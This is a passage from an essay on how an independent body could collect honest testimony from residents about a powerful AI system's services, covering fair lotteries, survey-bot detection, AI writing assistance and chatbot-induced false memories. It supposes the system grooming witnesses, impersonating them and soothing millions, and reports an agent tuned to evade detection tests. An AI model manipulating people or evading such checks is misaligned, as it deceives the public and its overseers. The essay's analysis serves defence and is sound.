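A random draw can select only people on the sampling frame, which is the list that witnesses come from. In the running case, the obvious frame is the system's own file of tenants, patients and pupils. If the system keeps the list, it can exclude anyone from even a fair lottery by leaving them off.

An independent body should keep the list from which witnesses are drawn and build it from several sources, such as the electoral roll, birth records and a street-by-street count of homes. It should also check the list against people it finds some other way. If 1% of residents are missing from it, a check of 300 residents picked at random on the streets and in institutions has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them (1 - 0.99³⁰⁰).

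The frame needs to cover people who don't live in ordinary households. The Household Pulse survey was designed to describe only civilians living outside institutions. A similar frame in the region would miss everyone in the prison and most people in the care homes, who depend on the system more than almost anyone else.

### A draw that nobody can steer

In December 1969, US officials held a public lottery to decide the order in which the military would call up young men during 1970. They drew 366 capsules from a bowl, one for each possible birthday. *Randomization and Social Affairs* (Fienberg, 1971) describes how two officials had prepared the capsules the weekend before, with a magazine editor watching. They put the January capsules in a box, added February's, and pushed the two months together with a cardboard divider. They did the same for each later month, which mixed the January capsules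 eleven times and the December capsules only once. They then shook the box and carried it up and down some stairs. At the drawing, someone poured the capsules into the bowl in public view, but nobody stirred them, and people drew mostly from the top.

In the lottery for the 1970 draft, men born late in the year were more likely to be called early. Starr (1997) reports in *Nonrandom Risk* that 109 of the 183 birthdays drawn earliest fell in the second half of the year. In a fair draw, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 2,000 times. Fienberg shows that the officials could have learned from the 1940 lottery. Their predecessors had added numbered capsules in batches of about 100 and stirred them with a paddle that witnesses thought was too short. No number between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws. Officials redesigned the procedure for the 1971 draft, and Starr finds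 no sign of bias in that draw.

The public watched the drawing in 1969, but almost nobody saw the mixing, which was faulty. For testimony, a similar fault would matter only if the order of the list were related to people's answers. Birthdays probably have very little to do with how satisfied people are, but many official files are sorted by address, and a badly mixed draw from one of those could skip a whole housing estate.

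A computer can mix ten million entries thoroughly, but then the public has to trust whoever runs it. The following procedure avoids that:

1. The keeper of the frame shuffles it into a secret order and numbers the entries. The keeper then publishes a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed an entry, along with the program that will pick the witnesses.
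2. Several parties who distrust each other, such as a tenants' union, a court and a foreign statistical office, each choose a long random number and seal it in an envelope. Each also leaves a sealed copy with a separate custodian.
3. They open the envelopes together in public and add up the numbers, keeping only a fixed number of final digits.
4. Anyone can feed the total into the published program, which turns it into a list of 2,000 positions on the frame.
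5. After the interviews, auditors compare the frame with its fingerprint and confirm that the people at those positions were the ones whom interviewers approached.

If even one party picks its number at random and keeps it secret until the opening, the total is equally likely to be any value, and the others can't predict or control it. Without the sealed copies, the last party to open its envelope could work out the result and, if it disliked it, claim to have lost its number. The keeper has to publish the fingerprint first because otherwise it could rearrange the list to put chosen people at the winning positions.

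Keeping the frame's order secret also helps prevent the system from learning the witnesses' names before any interviewer arrives. If the frame were alphabetical, the system could work out the names by matching the published positions to its own files. A dishonest keeper could still tell the system the names, so it would be better to split the frame between two bodies, with neither part usable alone.

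### Small groups and quotas

If 5,000 of a region's ten million people were prisoners, a simple draw of 2,000 would probably include no more than one of them. The usual solution is to stratify, or divide the frame into groups and draw from each separately. The keeper might draw 200 of the 5,000 prisoners and give each a weight of 25, so that prisoners count in the regional average in proportion to their real numbers.

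Stratifying is simple when the frame records each person's group and most of those drawn take part. It is harder for citizens' assemblies, in which a few dozen residents chosen partly by lot debate a public question. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) explains that organizers typically invite a large random sample, collect a pool of those willing to serve, and then use an algorithm to choose a panel that meets quotas for traits such as age, sex and education. Many panels may meet the quotas, and the algorithm determines how likely each one is to be chosen.

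Bailey Flanigan and colleagues have shown that several desirable properties of these algorithms conflict. In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, they described algorithms designed to make every volunteer's chance of selection as equal as the quotas allow. One of these, Leximin, raises the lowest chances as far as possible. In a second paper that year, they made the lottery transparent by reducing it to a list of, say, 1,000 panels, from which organizers can draw one in public with a lottery machine, but this slightly changes each person's chance of selection.

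Volunteers describe themselves when they join the pool, so they can lie about their traits. Someone who claims a trait that is scarce among the volunteers may be nearly certain of a seat. Flanigan and colleagues showed in 2024 that under Leximin, as the pool grows, dishonest volunteers can raise their chances by almost 100 percentage points. They also found a rule that resists such lies as well as any can, but it typically leaves many volunteers with no chance at all. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (Baharav and Flanigan, 2024) offers a compromise, an algorithm called Goldilocks that tries to avoid both very low and very high chances.

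De Azevedo and Gölz propose making every panel that meets the quotas equally likely, which they call maximum entropy. They compared the algorithms on real assembly lotteries, and the percentages below are averages over 47 of them.

| Algorithm | Lowest chance of any volunteer | Highest chance of any volunteer | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 8.0% | 97.5% | Volunteers can gain a lot by lying about their traits |
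| Goldilocks | 7.7% | 95.8% | Its guarantee against lying needs stronger assumptions |
| Maximum entropy | 3.4% | 90.9% | Chances are less equal, and a public lottery needs a much longer list of panels |

With maximum entropy, even a list of 10,000 panels could shift someone's chance of selection by up to 2.5 percentage points in a pool of 1,000. In return, the panel is as hard to predict as the quotas allow. De Azevedo and Gölz mention that this makes bribery harder, and it would matter at least as much against a system trying to influence witnesses in advance. The standard implementations of Leximin and Goldilocks, by contrast, choose among only a few possible panels. Under all three algorithms, the typical assembly had at least one volunteer who was almost certain of a seat and would be an obvious target.

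For a panel of 2,000 witnesses, a stratified draw straight from the frame seems better than any of these algorithms. They would be more useful for choosing perhaps 40 residents for long interviews, where a few refusals could easily leave out a whole group. Taking people's traits from the frame would stop volunteers from lying about them, though the system could then tamper with the records. No quota can correct for differences in willingness to talk. A panel may have the right number of comfortable, healthy men in their fifties and still leave out the miserable ones because they declined to take part.

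### Drawing the witnesses after the period they report on

If the system knows in January who will testify in December, it has most of the year to influence their testimony. It might give them better care, or gradually teach them to expect less. Drawing the witnesses in December, after the period they will report on, means the system has to guess who will be chosen.

Suppose it has groomed 10,000 of the ten million residents to give favourable reports. That is one in 1,000, so a draw of 2,000 will contain about two of them on average, and the chance of seven or more is about 0.5%. If each of the two says 10 instead of 4, the panel's average rises by 0.006 points, which is far too little to matter.

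By the same arithmetic, a late draw makes the system's task much harder. If grooming adds 6 points to a person's report, raising the panel's average by half a point means grooming one witness in twelve. That is 167 known people if the panel is drawn early, but if it is drawn late, the system has to groom about 830,000 residents to get the same result.

This protection is much weaker in small groups. To raise the prisoners' average by half a point, the system would have to groom only about 420 of the 5,000, no matter how late the draw takes place. Stratifying the sample ensures that prisoners are properly heard, but it doesn't make them harder for the system to reach.

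The protection disappears if the system talks to everyone. A random sample estimates what the whole population would report, including any effect the system has had on everyone. If daily contact through the clinics, schools and housing app raises every resident's rating by half a point, every possible panel will show the extra half point. A larger panel would only measure the distorted figure more precisely. Ten minutes of conversation with each of ten million people would take one person about 190 years without sleep, so no human official has ever been able to do this alone. A system that can hold millions of conversations at once could finish in an afternoon. Detecting the effect would require people the system has not reached, which a later section discusses.

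Late drawing also has practical drawbacks. Witnesses who don't know they will testify won't know to keep a diary, so they have to rely on memory, and it is hard to remember how one felt over a whole year. Asking about the past week and holding draws throughout the year would help. The interval between the draw and the interview should also be short, since names can leak. The keeper could draw 40 people each working morning and send interviewers the same day, rather than drawing 2,000 at once and taking ten weeks to interview them.

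Rotation means replacing witnesses after one or a few rounds. Keeping the same people makes it easier to see how individual lives change, but it also lets the system identify them and prepare them for the next round. One compromise is to keep 1,500 witnesses from the previous round and add 500 new ones. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, a gap of more than about 0.2 points between the two groups' average ratings is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap could come from grooming or from people learning to answer differently with practice. If the groups differ, the newcomers' answers are safer to rely on.

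### People who don't answer

Even the best draw decides only whom to ask. If people can decline, their feelings may again determine whose reports count. The system can exploit this without trying to change anyone's opinions. For example, it could schedule a hospital appointment during an interview or cancel a bus. A care-home manager could say that a resident is too ill to see visitors.

Biased selection causes less error with a small random invitation list than with an open call. Bradley and colleagues note that, for a given ρ, the error grows with the square root of the population in which selection first becomes biased. That population was perhaps 2,000 invitees for the Axios-Ipsos poll, but it may have been all 255 million US adults for the Household Pulse survey.

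The response rate alone determines the size of the possible error. Suppose 60% of respondents are satisfied. If half of the people invited responded, the satisfied share of everyone invited could be anywhere from 30% (if no non-respondents are satisfied) to 80% (if all of them are). At a response rate of 90%, the range shrinks to between 54% and 64%. Publishing this range would make it much harder to use a low response rate to hide dissatisfaction.

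Replacing refusers doesn't narrow the range. The replacements are people who agreed to talk, so the panel looks full but the refusers' experiences are still missing. If a panel needs substitutes to keep its size, the keeper should draw them in the same public lottery and use them in order, and the published response rate should still count everyone who refused. Otherwise an interviewer could give up quickly on a difficult household and move on to an easier one. *Alternates, Assemble!* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) addresses the related problem of choosing alternates for members who drop out of citizens' assemblies.

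Weighting the answers by age or education is easy but unreliable. The Household Pulse survey weighted its responses by education and race, among other things, and its estimates were still far off. Weighting works only if people who respond resemble those of the same age and education who don't, and there is no way to check whether the two groups are equally lonely.

Payment is probably the easiest way to get more people to take part. It helps those who would lose wages or need childcare but does little for a well-off person who distrusts the process, so it can change the mix of witnesses as well as their number. The money should come from the independent body and be the same for everyone, whatever they say. If the housing office offered faster repairs as the reward, that would repeat the disguised threat from the first section.

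A duty to attend, like jury service, would reach far more kinds of people. It would also protect witnesses, because a resident who is legally required to attend doesn't have to explain to her landlord or husband why she went. But a penalty for staying away is a threat, and people who resent being there may answer carelessly. Witnesses should therefore be required only to turn up and hear the questions, and must remain free to say nothing, a right that a later section covers. The interviewer should go to people who can't travel. The system should have no part in enforcing the duty.

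Following up even some of the people who didn't respond can show how they differ from those who did, without putting legal pressure on anyone. Suppose that 1,200 of 2,000 people respond and rate their lives at 7.0 on average. The keeper draws 200 of the other 800 at random, and experienced interviewers try again at different hours, in other languages or away from home. They persuade 160 of these people, who average 5.5. Because these 160 represent the 40% who didn't respond at first, the new estimate is 0.6 × 7.0 + 0.4 × 5.5 = 6.4. Weighting all 1,360 reports equally would have given 6.8.

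That estimate assumes that the last 40 refusers resemble the 160. Without this assumption, the average could be anywhere from 4.2 to 8.2 on a scale of 0 to 10 before the follow-up, and between about 6.0 and 6.8 afterwards. These ranges leave out chance variation in the draws. Follow-up needs a limit, because repeated requests can wear people down. It makes sense to keep trying people who were out or ill, and to stop when someone clearly says no.

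## Confirming that a report comes from a person

Even when witnesses are chosen by a fair draw, the replies may come from someone or something else. A machine can answer in a witness's place, or the witness can let an AI assistant write the answer. The second case is harder to detect because the witness is a real person and can pass a test of being human.

### Machines that answer surveys

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that completes online surveys by itself. One part reads each page, including any pictures and sound. OpenAI's o4-mini language model then chooses an answer that suits an invented person of a given age, education, income and party, and is consistent with that person's earlier answers. The first part enters the answer with human-like pauses, mouse movements and typing errors.

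Westwood gave the program 20 standard attention checks, questions meant to catch careless people and simple bots, and had it answer each one as 300 different invented people. It made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. When asked to do something easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution, it concealed its ability by declining 97.7% of the time. Westwood skipped the human-like typing in these trials to save time, so they mainly test the content of the answers.

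He calculates that 10 to 52 such respondents could have changed which candidate led in national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. Those polls averaged about 1,600 respondents.

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing a survey from a link is much easier than joining a well-run panel, building up a history there and avoiding detection. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply, and two of the five have worked for or advised Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants. Westwood thinks polls that draw addresses at random are probably immune.

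Neither point is very reassuring in the region. A fraudster has to invent a panel member and hope that the survey picks them, but if reports arrive through the housing app, the system can wait for the draw and answer in place of whoever is picked. Drawing witnesses late makes it harder to groom them but doesn't prevent this impersonation.

False answers can make a service look better than it is, even if nobody intends it. *Using Epidemiological Test Diagnostics to Select Fraud Detection Methods* describes a survey of Californian families that received 1.4 fraudulent records for every valid one. The bots' answers indicated shorter waits for children's specialist care than the real families reported.

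### Catching machines by their behaviour

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept the five that worked best, which included instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read and checks on typing rhythm. Every commercial agent running on simple instructions failed at least one of the five, as did 2.4% of the people. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% to 41%.

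A study funded by Prolific found far less AI use. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and 16% of responses from a thirteenth, Amazon Mechanical Turk. Mechanical Turk also had the highest rate in the other study. Westwood points out that outsiders can't check Prolific's result, because the company hasn't released its detector.

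The most worrying result for the region is that four of the five tests never caught the final version of an agent whose designer knew all the tests and could practise on the survey. The designer didn't try to evade the fifth because that would have broken web browsers' terms of use. The agent cost $6.23 to run per survey, and each survey paid $1, so Zhang and colleagues doubt that anyone could make money with it. But the system doesn't need to profit from each reply, and at that price it could answer for all 2,000 witnesses for less than $12,500.

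Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, looked for patterns across a person's whole set of answers. They had language models imitate real respondents to three surveys from before 2020. The imitations answered more of the optional questions, kept their answers more even in length, gave fewer very short replies and stayed slightly closer to the question. The detector that Wang and colleagues built needs only five replies known to be human. For each cue c, it finds the median μ among those replies and their typical distance from it, σ. It then scores respondent r on whichever cue looks most like a machine:

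score(r) = max over c of [± (c(r) - μ) / σ]

For each cue, positive values are more machine-like. At a setting that wrongly flags 5% of real people, the detector caught 27.7% of the imitations, compared with 12.0% for the best existing detectors. If 100 of the region's 2,000 reports were false, the detector would flag about 28 of them along with 95 genuine ones, so most of the reports an auditor discarded for being flagged would be from real people.

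In *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) warn that the makers of such agents can learn what to avoid from each published set of tests. They favour physical checks such as video and eye tracking, which would at least be expensive to fake. With a superintelligent system, it seems safest to assume that any remote test will eventually fail, and to have a person meet the witness face to face.

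### When an assistant writes the answer

In a survey that Westwood cites, 34.3% of Prolific participants said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. Many may have used it only to make their sentences clearer, but this can also change how they come across.

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 people in the UK to write paragraphs giving their political opinions. An AI model then wrote its own version of each opinion, which the writers could edit to match their view. They left it unchanged 77% of the time and preferred it to their own paragraph 63% of the time. Readers who didn't know which was which rated the writers of the AI versions as 9.6 points more optimistic on a 100-point scale, 9.1 points more hopeful and 3.7 points less angry.

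The distortion was smaller when the model had the writer's whole paragraph to rework, but it didn't disappear. In a follow-up, warning people about such effects didn't reliably change how often they edited the AI's text or chose it over their own.

A care-home resident who has an assistant tidy up her complaint may therefore sound calmer than she is, and she may sincerely approve the result. These experiments dealt with politics, so we don't know how large the shift would be when people describe their own lives. The shift may also vary by topic. *Playing with the dials of belief* argues that a more soothing assistant could mute anger about policing more than anger about taxes.

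An assistant can also change what the writer thinks. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early large language model set up to argue one side. People with the assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with its side, according to Waldron (2023), *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*. They were also more likely to express that opinion in a survey afterwards.

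Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found a similar drift in two further experiments with 2,582 participants, published in 2026 (abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*). According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the AI's biased suggestions shifted people's attitudes more than ready-made arguments did, and warning people about the bias before or after they wrote didn't prevent the shift.

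*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on 19 interviews and the logs of 1,291 writing sessions. An AI assistant's suggestions often appear before writers have worked out what they think, and the writers start judging the suggestion instead of finishing their own thought. Topics the assistant raised were more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after accounting for text the writer had accepted directly. An auditor therefore can't recover a witness's own account by deleting the assistant's sentences. Asking the witness whether the assistant influenced them wouldn't help much either, because the writers in the study felt fully in control.

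The assistants in these co-writing experiments were deliberately one-sided, and people's views about social media may be easier to shift than their sense of their own pain. But a resident who has never put her loneliness into words has to decide what to call it as she writes, and she could easily accept an assistant's suggestion instead of choosing her own words. She should give her first account without an assistant, speaking aloud if writing is difficult.

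### Ways to confirm that a person is answering

An interviewer can meet the witness in person or, more strictly, take the report in a supervised room without phones or computers. People who know the witness can also vouch for them. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) discusses digital credentials that prove someone is a unique human without naming them.

| Remedy | What it confirms | Whom it tends to exclude | Who must be trustworthy |
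|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance in person | The person on the list is present | People who can't travel or fear showing their papers | The interviewer and the keeper of the identity records |
| Supervised room without devices | No machine helps during the session | People who need a device to read, hear or speak | The supervisors and whoever checks the room |
| Vouching | People who know the witness recognize them | Isolated people and new arrivals | The vouchers, who may collude or have power over the witness |
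| Personhood credential | One real person collected the credential | People without documents, or without a device to hold the credential | The issuer and the makers of the software |

A paper credential would work roughly like this. An official checks a resident's identity, crosses her name off a list and lets her draw one sealed card from a drum. Each card contains a different code. The code she hands in with her report shows that the report came with a card given to somebody on the list, but the official can't tell whose.

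A method called a blind signature does the same thing digitally:

1. The issuing office publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. It chooses them so that raising a number to the power e and then to the power d gives back the original number, if you keep only the remainder after dividing by N.
2. The resident picks a random code m and a random mask r. She sends the office m × rᵉ, which reveals nothing about m.
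3. The office checks her identity and raises what she sent to the power d, which gives mᵈ × r. It does this only once per person.
4. She divides by r. This leaves mᵈ, the office's signature on a code that it has never seen.
5. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power e, which should give m, and can reject a code that someone has already used.

A dishonest office could sign codes for people who don't exist, so observers should count the residents who come in and compare the total with the number of signatures. Requiring signatures from several independent offices would be safer still.

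A credential also can't stop its owner from selling it or handing it to an AI agent. Westwood similarly points out that identity checks can confirm that a human starts a survey but not that the same human finishes it. The substitute could also be another person. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports evidence from the researcher Litman that some apparent bots were people in other countries answering for money.

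The simplest arrangement, and probably the best for a panel of 2,000, is for the independent body to send an interviewer to each witness. The interviewer confirms the witness's identity and takes the report in a room without devices. If a witness has no identity papers, someone else can vouch for them, as long as that person isn't their landlord, employer or carer. Credentials would be more useful for anything a witness sends in later from home.

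Stricter checks can distort the sample. Tchernichovski and Jacoby expect undocumented workers and political minorities to be among those most likely to refuse biometric identification. Suppose 5% of a region's residents stay away because of the checks and would have rated their lives at 4 on average, while everyone else averages 7. Their absence raises the regional average only from 6.85 to 7.0, but the sample loses all of their testimony.

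Proof that a witness is human does not show whether anyone pressed or persuaded them. Marty Tankleff confessed in person to police officers who knew who he was. A tenant could pass every check in the table and then repeat what her husband told her to say, or what a year of talking to a friendly assistant has led her to believe. Auditors should avoid labels such as "verified", which could make readers trust a report more than the checks justify.

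### People who need help to testify

A ban on assistance would prevent some young children, people with dementia and people who speak through a device from testifying. Some of them need less help than others assume. A six-year-old can often point to the drawing of a face that shows how school feels, and someone who can't remember last week may still be able to say whether she is in pain now.

When a person can't report their own experience, a relative or nurse can report for them as a proxy. A proxy's report is not experiential testimony, because it describes somebody else's experience. Proxies have to infer feelings from behaviour, and they have their own worries and interests. In dementia care, relatives tend to rate a person's quality of life lower than the person does. A nurse may be reluctant to report that patients on her own ward are miserable.

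An AI aid can shape a person's report even when it seems to keep their own voice. For example, a man who can't speak might use a device in which a language model turns a few eye movements into full sentences. If it offers him four sentences and he picks one, he has supplied two bits of information, however long the sentence is. The model has chosen the wording and the range of feelings on offer. The habit Bhat and colleagues describe, of reacting to suggestions, would probably be stronger here, because writing his own sentence could take him several minutes.

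Human helpers can also supply someone's words without meaning to. In facilitated communication, a helper supports a nonspeaking person's hand or arm while they type. When researchers showed the two people different pictures, the typed answers tended to name the picture the helper had seen. Auditors could test an AI communication device similarly, by showing the witness an object the device cannot detect and asking what it was. Passing would show that the witness can communicate a simple fact through the device, but the device might still distort what they say about their feelings.

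The choice between proxies and AI aids depends partly on how their errors combine. If 200 proxies each misjudge by about 2 points, some too high and others too low, their average will typically be off by 2/√200, or about 0.14 points. Averaging won't remove a shared tendency to rate people a point too low. Auditors can estimate this bias by asking proxies about people who can still answer for themselves, although the bias may differ for those who can't.

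An AI aid could report each person's experience more accurately than a human proxy and still carry a greater risk of distorting the average, because a single software update could raise all 200 reports by half a point. If auditors measured the shift one month, the system could change it the next. Human proxies therefore seem safer wherever the system could influence the aid, even though they will misreport many people's experiences.

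Anything a person can convey directly should take priority, even just a yes or no, and the record should state who or what helped. Someone with early dementia could choose their own proxies and explain how they show distress. Two proxies who don't live or work together would be better than one, and auditors should keep their reports separate from first-hand testimony. When an AI aid is the only option, its builder should have no connection to the superintelligent system. The aid should run the same software that auditors tested, and rejecting all its suggestions should be as easy as accepting one.

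## Asking questions without leading the answers

A witness who speaks for herself, in a room without devices, can still give a distorted report if the questions steer her. *InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defines a leading question as one that hints at the answer the interviewer wants, builds in an assumption or pushes the person some other way. For example, "How much has the new evening routine helped you?" assumes that the routine has helped.

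An auditor can spot a leading question by reading it. Other interview choices are harder to check and usually involve a trade-off, because an interview that collects more detail also gives the interviewer more chances to influence the answers.

### Who writes the questions and who follows them up

Whoever writes the questions decides what people get a chance to complain about. The system knows residents' lives better than a committee would, so it might write very relevant questions. But it could also ask about improvements, such as better food, and leave out the evenings, which haven't improved. It seems safest for the independent body to write the questions and let the system suggest a limited number of additions, but no deletions. Without a limit, the system could suggest so many questions about food that there would be no time for anything else.

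With fixed questions, an auditor can read one page and know what all 2,000 witnesses were asked. But follow-up questions draw out more detail. Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, had a chatbot survey 1,800 Americans and ask some of them one follow-up per question. Those people gave more specific answers on political and economic topics, with more reasons. However, the average chat took six minutes instead of three, and the extra words were similar to those other respondents had already used. The follow-ups may have added detail on familiar themes without uncovering many new ones.

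Follow-up questions can also bias the results even when each one is harmless on its own. Suppose that 40% of residents rate their evenings below 5, and the interviewer asks only these people to explain their rating. If a quarter of them reconsider and raise their rating by 2 points, the regional average rises by 0.4 × 0.25 × 2 = 0.2 points. "Could you say why?" is a neutral question, so an auditor would find the problem only by comparing how often the interviewer asked it after good and bad answers. The interviewer can prevent this bias by asking the same number of follow-ups whatever the person says.

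### Ratings and free speech

A rating from 0 to 10 is quick to give and easy to compare, but it leaves out the reasons behind it. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three hypothetical people who give the same rating against immigration. One can't find a flat, another likes his immigrant colleagues but thinks the numbers are too high, and the third is repeating what her family believes. Similarly, two tenants may both rate their lives at 4, one because her husband has died and the other because of damp, and the system can do something only about the damp.

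Answers in a witness's own words can reveal the difference, but whoever condenses them for the system can change their meaning. Reading the summary back to the witness may not catch this, because people tend to agree with what is read to them. When Barari and colleagues' chatbot labelled people's reasons for their view of the economy and asked if the labels were right, respondents confirmed 96% of them. Human coders who later read a sample of the answers agreed with only 67%. The coders may have misunderstood some people, but respondents chose "none of the above" less than 5% of the time, while coders thought it was the right choice for 10 to 40% of answers.

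It would be better to ask the witness for her own one-sentence summary before she hears anyone else's. Auditors could then check the official version against it.

### Reports in the moment and reports from memory

People reporting on the past year rely on memory, which doesn't give every hour equal weight. In a trial published in 2003, the physician Donald Redelmeier, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and a colleague studied patients having a colonoscopy. For half of them, the doctor left the instrument in place for up to three extra minutes at the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. These patients had more discomfort in total, yet they remembered the procedure as less unpleasant than the others did. A system could similarly get more favorable annual reports by making the last week of the year pleasant.

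Three methods bring the report closer to the experience.

| Method | How it works | What it gains | How someone could influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience sampling | A device signals at random times, and the person answers a few short questions about that moment | It needs almost no memory | By choosing when the signals come, or distracting people at bad moments so that they don't answer |
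| Day reconstruction | The person divides yesterday into episodes, notes what happened in each, and rates how it felt | It covers a whole day without interrupting it | By suggesting which episodes mattered, or what people usually feel in them |
| Hurlburt's descriptive experience sampling | The person notes what was in their experience just before a random beep, and a trained interviewer asks about a few of these moments within about a day | It gives by far the most detail about each moment | Through long, repeated interviews that teach the person what counts as a good answer |

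Day reconstruction, which Kahneman and colleagues introduced in 2004, also shows how much the length of an episode matters. Suppose a care-home resident spends two hours with her family, which she rates at 9, ten hours alone at 4, and four hours with staff at 6. Weighted by time, her day averages:

(2 × 9 + 10 × 4 + 4 × 6)/16 = 5.1

The plain average of the three ratings is 6.3. A general question about her day might get an even higher answer if the visit is what she remembers best.

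Experience sampling usually runs on a phone, which the system might control. A pad of paper and a cheap beeper with no network connection would work instead, and the independent body could decide by lottery when it beeps.

### How well do people know their own experience?

The psychologist Russell Hurlburt and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel debated this question in a 2007 book, *Describing Inner Experience?* They gave a young woman they call Melanie a beeper that went off at random, and interviewed her together about what had been in her mind when it sounded.

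Schwitzgebel thinks that people are often wrong even about their current experience. For example, many believe they see most of the scene in front of them clearly. If you look straight ahead and slowly bring in a playing card from the side, you probably won't be able to tell its suit until it is almost in front of you. He also notes that around 1950, most Americans whom researchers asked said they dreamed mainly in black and white, while people today mostly report colour. He doubts that dreams themselves changed so much. It seems more likely that people borrowed their descriptions from black-and-white films and photographs.

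Hurlburt accepts that people are poor judges of what their experience is generally like. Someone who says "I always think in words" may find that few of the moments she samples contain any words. But he argues that people can describe a single recent moment fairly accurately if the interviewer helps them set aside their assumptions, and that they improve over several days. He avoids asking "What were you thinking?" because the person may not have been thinking anything.

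Schwitzgebel replies that practice could make Melanie's reports more consistent without making them more accurate. She may just be learning what Hurlburt expects, and nobody can look into her mind to find out.

They both distrust the kind of broad judgment needed to answer "How satisfied are you with your life?", and for the region this agreement matters more than their disagreement. Questions about particular moments seem safer. Few of Schwitzgebel's doubts are about things as stark as severe pain, so it would be a mistake to use the unreliability of introspection as a reason to dismiss a resident who says she is in agony.

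An unsure witness is also easier to lead. A simple model shows why. Suppose that a tenant's own sense is that her life is a 4, and the interviewer mentions that people in her position usually say 8. Let σ be how unsure she is of her own feeling and τ how unreliable she thinks the hint is. If she combines the two sensibly, the weight she gives to the hint is:

σ²/(σ² + τ²)

With σ = 1 and τ = 2, the weight is 0.2 and she reports 4.8. If she is twice as unsure (σ = 2), the weight is 0.5 and she reports 6. Both answers are reasonable, because it makes sense to listen to someone who seems to know something you don't. An interviewer should therefore ask how sure she is before saying anything else about the topic, and accept "I don't know" as a complete answer.

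### False memories after interviews with a chatbot

Psychologists have known for decades that the wording of a question can alter what witnesses report. In an experiment by Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer, people who watched a film of a car accident estimated the cars' speed differently depending on whether the question said the cars "hit" or "bumped" each other.

Chan, Pataranutaporn, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. One group then went straight to a memory test. The others first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One asked whether there was a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. Some people answered on a written form, some to a chatbot that only read out the questions,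 and some to a chatbot that used a language model to comment on each answer. The researchers had told the last chatbot to agree with people and reinforce their answers. If someone said there was a camera, it praised their attention to detail and explained how useful the footage of the car would be.

The table gives the number of false memories as a share of the five possible ones.

| Interview before the memory test | Straight afterwards | One week later |
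|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

Misleading questions raised the rate of false memories by about 11 percentage points even on paper. Having a scripted chatbot ask them made no clear difference, since the gap between the two could easily be chance. Agreement and praise from the chatbot added almost another 10 points. So a designer who wants to reduce false memories has at least as much to gain from fixing the questions as from restraining the chatbot.

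The agreeable chatbot had produced more false memories than the written form, but a week later the gap had halved because people in the other groups had formed more of them. Those who had talked to the agreeable chatbot were still more confident in their false memories than people who had not been interviewed. An auditor couldn't have identified the false reports by waiting or by asking witnesses how sure they were.

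The experiment shows what a chatbot can do when instructed to be agreeable, but not how often an ordinary one would mislead people. A follow-up, *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), tested chatbots that slip small falsehoods into a conversation about an article. Among its 180 participants, a misleading chatbot produced more false recollections than a misleading written summary. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* notes that the study tested only immediate recall, and of material that meant little to the participants personally. The two studies share most of their authors, so the second is not an independent replication.

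A chatbot can also help witnesses remember. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, some mock witnesses gave a first account to a carefully managed chatbot, some gave one to a person, and some gave none. When a human interviewer questioned everyone a week later, both groups that had given an early account remembered more, and more accurately. Putting an experience into words soon afterwards seems to preserve the memory, as long as the listener adds nothing.

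In all these studies, researchers can count errors because they know what was in the video or article. Nobody would have such a record to check against if an agreeable interviewer persuaded a resident that her lonely winter had been peaceful.

### What AI interviewers do now

The voice interviewers that Tirumala, Jain and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* consist of three programs in a chain:

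1. Speech recognition turns the witness's voice into text.
2. A language model reads the text and decides what to ask next.
3. Speech synthesis reads the question aloud.

Transcription loses tone of voice, so "I'm fine" looks the same whether the person says it cheerfully or through tears. Real-time transcription also gets about 11% of words wrong on average, or about 65 in a 600-word account, and one missing "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Keeping the audio would let someone correct the text later, but it would also make the witness easier to identify.

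Newer systems can process speech directly. In late 2025, Wuttke and colleagues used one, alongside a text version, to interview people in Germany about migration. They gave the model a list of core questions and told it to stay neutral, listen actively and ask follow-ups without steering. It began by reminding people that there were no right or wrong answers.

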